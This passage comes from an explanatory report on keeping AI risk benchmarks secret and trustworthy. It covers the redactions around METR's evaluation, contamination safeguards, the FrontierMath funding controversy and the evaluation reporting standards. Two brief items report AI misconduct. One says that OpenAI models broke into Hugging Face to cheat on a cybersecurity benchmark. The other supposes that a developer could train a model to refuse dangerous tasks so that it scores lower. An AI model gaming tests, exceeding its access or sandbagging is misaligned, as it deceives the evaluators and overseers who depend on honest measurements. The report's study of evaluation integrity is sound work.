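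AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covered only well-defined tasks and was highly uncertain. A risk-assessment figure had again become a headline, but this time an outside evaluator had published it as a warning.

The public cannot check the main evidence behind that warning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but not what the material contained. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to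 companies.

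## Design and publication choices that keep risk tests from becoming targets

Anthropic's redactions kept the public from checking much of METR's evidence, but the people who make risk tests often keep their own material secret too. Developers can train on a test they can read, and seeing their rivals' scores gives them a reason to. A test maker can hide the tasks, change them often, or publish results in a form that is hard to turn into a ranking, though all of these choices have drawbacks.

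| Choice | What it helps prevent | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Memorised answers | Outsiders cannot check the questions | CyScenarioBench |
| Canary string | Accidental training on the files | Works only if developers filter for it | Terminal-Bench |
| Password-protected files | Automatic collection of the answers from the web | No protection against deliberate use | Advice from OpenAI |
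| Zero data retention | Leaks through a provider's stored records | Fewer ways to run a model | METR |
| Undisclosed topics | Practice on similar tasks | Readers cannot judge what a score means | Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons |
| Fresh tasks each round | Memorised answers and narrow practice | Repeated expense, and trends that are harder to follow | Scale AI's remake of a school mathematics test |
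| Different tasks for each laboratory | One laboratory's leak helping another | Scores that are not comparable | CyScenarioBench |
| Grading by people | Training against an automatic grader | Slow and expensive | OpenAI's GDPval |
| No leaderboard | Competition for rank | Others can compile one | METR's time horizon |
| Bands or pass/fail | Competition over small differences | Hides gradual progress | Levels in safety frameworks |
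| Later or less frequent results | Use in launch publicity | Warnings arrive late | METR, though for lack of staff time |

### Keeping answers out of training data

A held-out set can leak during testing, because the tester has to send the questions to the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question, may store it, and could include it in a later training run. METR therefore requires zero data retention for its private tasks, which means the company running the model does not keep the prompts or answers. For models that anyone can download, METR has to find a hosting company that offers zero data retention and runs the model correctly.

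Zero data retention can conflict with safety monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without retention, and Anthropic plans to let customers store the data on their own systems while automated monitoring runs there. A tester who does not qualify must either leave private tasks on Anthropic's servers for 30 days or not test the model.

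Protecting the questions can also make a result less precise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For data security, Epoch AI used the hosting company Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own service. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems, retrying each until the run finished. The usual private set had 290 problems, so the smaller sample made the standard error about 1.7 times as large (√(290/100)).

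Benchmark makers who publish their tests can still reduce the risk of accidental contamination. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended password-protecting test files and strictly filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers placed in test files. A web scraper cannot read a password-protected file, even if the password is posted beside it for human visitors. A canary string can also reveal that a model developer failed to filter, because a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on a marked file.

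Neither method stops a developer from deliberately training on the test, and a canary string does not help if someone copies a question into a forum post without it. A capable model may also search for the answers itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

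Another solution is to use problems that have no answer key. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate set of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. A computer can check a proposed solution to each one, so Epoch AI can grade a model without knowing the answer. This removes the risk of a leak, but each problem stops being useful as a test once someone publishes a solution. The method also requires tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Such tasks are common in mathematics and some hacking but rarer in laboratory biology.

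### Making practice on similar tasks less useful

A developer can prepare a model for a secret test by training it on similar tasks. Critics raised this problem with METR's time horizon, because METR had published its task topics. A test maker could also keep the topics secret, but then readers would learn little from the score.

Anthropic came close to doing this in its report on Claude Opus 4, which described a private set of 33 questions only as a test of knowledge about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) object in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers cannot tell whether the questions require a model to recall facts or make plans, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or precise technical instructions. Those differences matter a great deal in judging how much the model could help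 an attacker.

Irregular discloses more about CyScenarioBench. It keeps the scenarios private and does not base them on published hacking challenges, but it describes what they contain. In some, the model has to extract login details from simulated recordings of meetings. A developer could create similar exercises from that description, but training on them would probably teach the model a real skill, because the description reveals the kind of work and not the solution.

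Writing fresh tasks for each round protects against memorisation even if the old ones have leaked. When Scale AI rewrote a popular school mathematics test, some models' scores fell, which is good evidence that new questions can expose inflated scores. But practice on similar tasks can still raise scores, and new tasks can become too easy just as quickly as old ones. METR released its enlarged suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. Keeping most of the tasks private had not prevented this, because the models had become better at the work.

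Giving each company different tasks limits the damage from a leak. A company that finds its tasks in its server logs learns nothing specific about the tasks its rivals will face. It could still train on the tasks it has seen, so the evaluator also needs to replace them before testing that company's next model.

The drawback of giving each laboratory unique CyScenarioBench tasks is that nobody can compare the scores directly. Some of the 15-point gap between Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber in the Fable 5.2 launch table could come from differences in task difficulty. An evaluator could estimate how much by running one reference model on both sets. If it scored 50% on one company's tasks and 40% on the other's, about 10 points of a gap between the companies' models might come from the tasks. Without such a correction, the table's ranking is weak evidence, and putting the two scores in one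 row encourages readers to compare them, which the table's footnote warns against.

Human grading also makes practice harder because a panel of experts cannot score millions of training attempts the way a program can. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

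Testing one model takes METR about 1,000 runs. If a person spent 30 minutes grading each one, the work would take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. METR instead scores the runs with programs and uses people to check for cheating. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several reviewers examine those runs and decide whether to change the score. This takes much less staff time, but it leaves the basic task easy for a developer to imitate.

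### Giving companies less to compete over

Hiding the tasks does nothing to discourage a race for the highest score. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on outside organisations' private datasets in a sealed environment. This protects strongly against contamination, but NIST also plans a public leaderboard that names every model (NIST, 2026). The initial tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* present the programme as a way to speed up AI innovation, so competition among developers helps it achieve its purpose, but the same design would be a poor choice for a test of dangerous abilities.

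An evaluator can give developers less reason to compete for the top score by publishing bands instead of exact scores. The leading CyberGym scores in June 2026 ranged from 81.8% for GPT-5.5 to 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In ten-point bands, they would all have been in the 80s, and OpenAI would have had no record to announce. GPT-5.4, at 79.0%, would have been one band lower despite being only 2.8 points behind GPT-5.5. Bands therefore remove most competition over small differences, but make differences that cross a boundary more important. They also hide progress within a band, which forecasters want to see.

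A pass/fail result goes further and suits a safety framework, where what matters is whether a model needs stronger safeguards. It can still attract publicity, as when Sam Altman announced GPT-5.3-Codex's "High" cybersecurity rating as news. None of these formats works if developers can run the test themselves. CyberGym's tasks are public, so OpenAI and Anthropic could publish exact scores whatever its makers preferred.

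If an evaluator publishes a risk score three weeks after a model launches, the company cannot advertise it in the launch announcement, but customers and governments also have to wait for the warning. The evaluator can spare governments the wait by giving them and the developer the result immediately and publishing it later, though the developer then still has a private score to aim for.

### METR's choices

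The METR researcher who defended the time horizon in a personal capacity in 2026 also listed what METR had done to limit the pressure the metric might create. METR did not colour-code models by company on its chart or publish a leaderboard. It discussed risks in several sections of the original paper and added caveats and follow-up studies. It also kept many of the tasks private, though mainly to protect the measurements.

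Leaving out company colours makes readers more likely to notice the overall trend than the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic. On its web page, METR also tries to prevent common misreadings. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and asks readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models.

These measures probably have a modest effect. The chart still names every model, so anyone can read a ranking from it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also lists METR's figures on a public site for comparing benchmarks, and journalists can repeat a horizon of "a working week" without the caveats. METR's irregular timing may do more to keep time horizons out of launch tables, but METR attributes that timing to limited capacity rather than design.

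The researcher also considered stronger measures: releasing numbers less often, making a worse benchmark, or seeking less publicity. None seemed appealing at the time, though the researcher thought they might later. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so just before an annual update the public could be relying on a figure about a tenth of the current one. A deliberately worse benchmark would mislead policymakers as well as marketers. Less publicity would give companies less to compete over but would also defeat much of the chart's purpose, which is to inform the public.

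### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is the clearest example of a test that was secret from almost everyone except one of the companies it measured. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed under confidentiality agreements. According to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in common online editors. Many people assumed that only Epoch AI would have the questions.

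*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* calls o3's 25% score on FrontierMath the highlight of OpenAI's announcement of the model on December 20, 2024. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark for the first time, but did not disclose that OpenAI had access to the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the contributing mathematicians had believed their work would stay private and be used only by Epoch AI.

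The full terms came out in January 2025, after the LessWrong post. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's competitors.

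Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised, saying that the contract had barred the organisation from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had still been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had told only some of them.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Commenters wanted the agreement in writing, but one contributor doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

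Several critics thought that even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it would keep the main advantage of having them, which was being able to use them to choose between training methods. With the answers, it could test small experimental models and partly trained versions as often as it liked. If Epoch AI ran the test only on finished models, OpenAI would get one score per release, which is far less useful for choosing between methods.

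OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and no public evidence contradicts this. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had probably received the problems too late to make much use of them for o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model independently.

For that purpose, Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems. A large gap between a model's score on these problems and its score on the rest would suggest an unfair advantage. OpenAI would own the holdout problems too and receive the questions, but not the solutions. Besiroglu had first written as if the set already existed, but Glazer said it was still in development.

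A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal only a large gap in scores. If a model scores about 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and the holdout problems are equally hard, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)), or about 6.7 percentage points. The holdout score would have to be roughly 13 points lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI could also hire mathematicians to solve the 50 holdout problems, although that would require a deliberate effort to defeat the check.

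OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but it had not been involved in OpenAI's runs and could not tell which explanation was right. The disagreement made independent testing more important. The gap is large enough that readers need to know who ran the test, though it is not evidence of cheating.

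### Who should control a secret test

The FrontierMath dispute was mostly about access and disclosure, and only partly about money. In 2025, xAI gave Epoch AI money and computing credits to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI disclosed this, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. Grok 4 scored 2% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, partly because of connection errors, and Epoch AI published the score. The payment did not suppress this unflattering result, but payment can still influence an evaluator that hopes for more business.

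A risk evaluation needs at least the same independence. Someone other than the developer should own the tasks, decide who can read them, run the test and publish the findings. A developer that holds the answers could use them to raise its model's score. If the model is near a capability threshold, the developer could instead lower the score by training the model to refuse those tasks.

Independent control is not always possible. Developers know best how to elicit their own models' abilities, and evaluators often depend on them for access to unreleased versions. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, which might not otherwise have existed. Epoch AI's current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, still discloses OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the problem set.

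### What outsiders lose when tests are secret

Outsiders found many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro because they could read the questions. FrontierMath, by contrast, had only 12 public problems out of 350. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of the collection, correcting 135 problems and removing another 12. Most of these problems had been in use since early 2025. Errors are likely in any set of research-level problems, but more readers might have found them sooner. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI had discovered that one of the public problems contained a mistake and that several models were correctly answering it as written.

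Private tasks are also expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated from job advertisements that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The commenter assumed about 1,000 problems, over three times as many as OpenAI commissioned, so the real cost may have been lower. At the advertised rate of $300 to $1,000 per problem, fees for 300 problems would have totaled $90,000 to $300,000, not including salaries or checking. A small nonprofit that has to replace its tasks regularly may struggle to pay for them without a company's help, and the conflict over FrontierMath began with that kind of funding.

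Government evaluators have not settled how much to reveal. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation where feasible. UK AISI notes that the Canadian proposal also allows "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold datasets about weapons or hacking and details of how to get around safeguards. This is sensible for dangerous material, but it does not settle how to handle a harmless mathematics question that loses its value once developers have seen it.

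METR has a useful compromise, which is to keep most tasks private but publish its analysis code and data on how models performed. Nguyen and Fithian could therefore test the shape of METR's curve without seeing the private tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. An evaluator can also share the tasks privately with governments or other testers, and publish a small random sample with records of the models' attempts.

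### Reporting standards

Two standards from 2025 are meant to make evaluations easier to trust when the public cannot see everything. One covers what developers report about their tests, and the other covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. METR staff contributed to both, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under these criteria, developers should describe the threat, the number and type of questions, how answers were graded, which tools the model had and how human experts performed. They should also state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. If a detail is too sensitive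 to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

Stating in advance what would rule an ability in or out could also make a score less useful for advertising, because readers would compare it with a level of danger, not just a rival's score. The independent statement addresses the main weakness of secret tests, because although readers still have to trust someone, that person does not work for the developer.

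Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

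The missing details could change how a reader judged the risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version in which each question had one correct choice. The test's makers recommended a harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct choice, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used but did not explain that the easier one might fail to show an improvement. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, it scored higher than experts on three of six tests and close to them on the rest, although the human scores on one test came from a harder version.

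Following STREAM can make it harder to keep developers from practicing for a test, because a better description of the test also helps them imitate it. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example preserves many of the benefits of a private test. For Anthropic's set of 33 questions, one example would reveal 3% of the questions and help readers understand much better what the score means. That seems worthwhile, at least if the example contains nothing dangerous. But STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test. The first version also leaves out cybersecurity and AI research, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.

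The other standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and lists Conrad Stosz and Karson Elmgren as its first two authors. The standard covers evaluators' independence, their access to models and the transparency of their work. FrontierMath's two main problems were a lack of independence and a lack of transparency, since the sponsor owned the test and controlled when Epoch AI could name the sponsor.

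A standard of this kind is hard to enforce from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study twelve evaluation projects and found that it fitted some of them imperfectly because it was designed for outside tests of developers' systems. The contracts were also confidential, so the study judged access and independence from public signs. The same method would probably not have revealed OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath in November 2024, when the contract barred Epoch AI from mentioning them.
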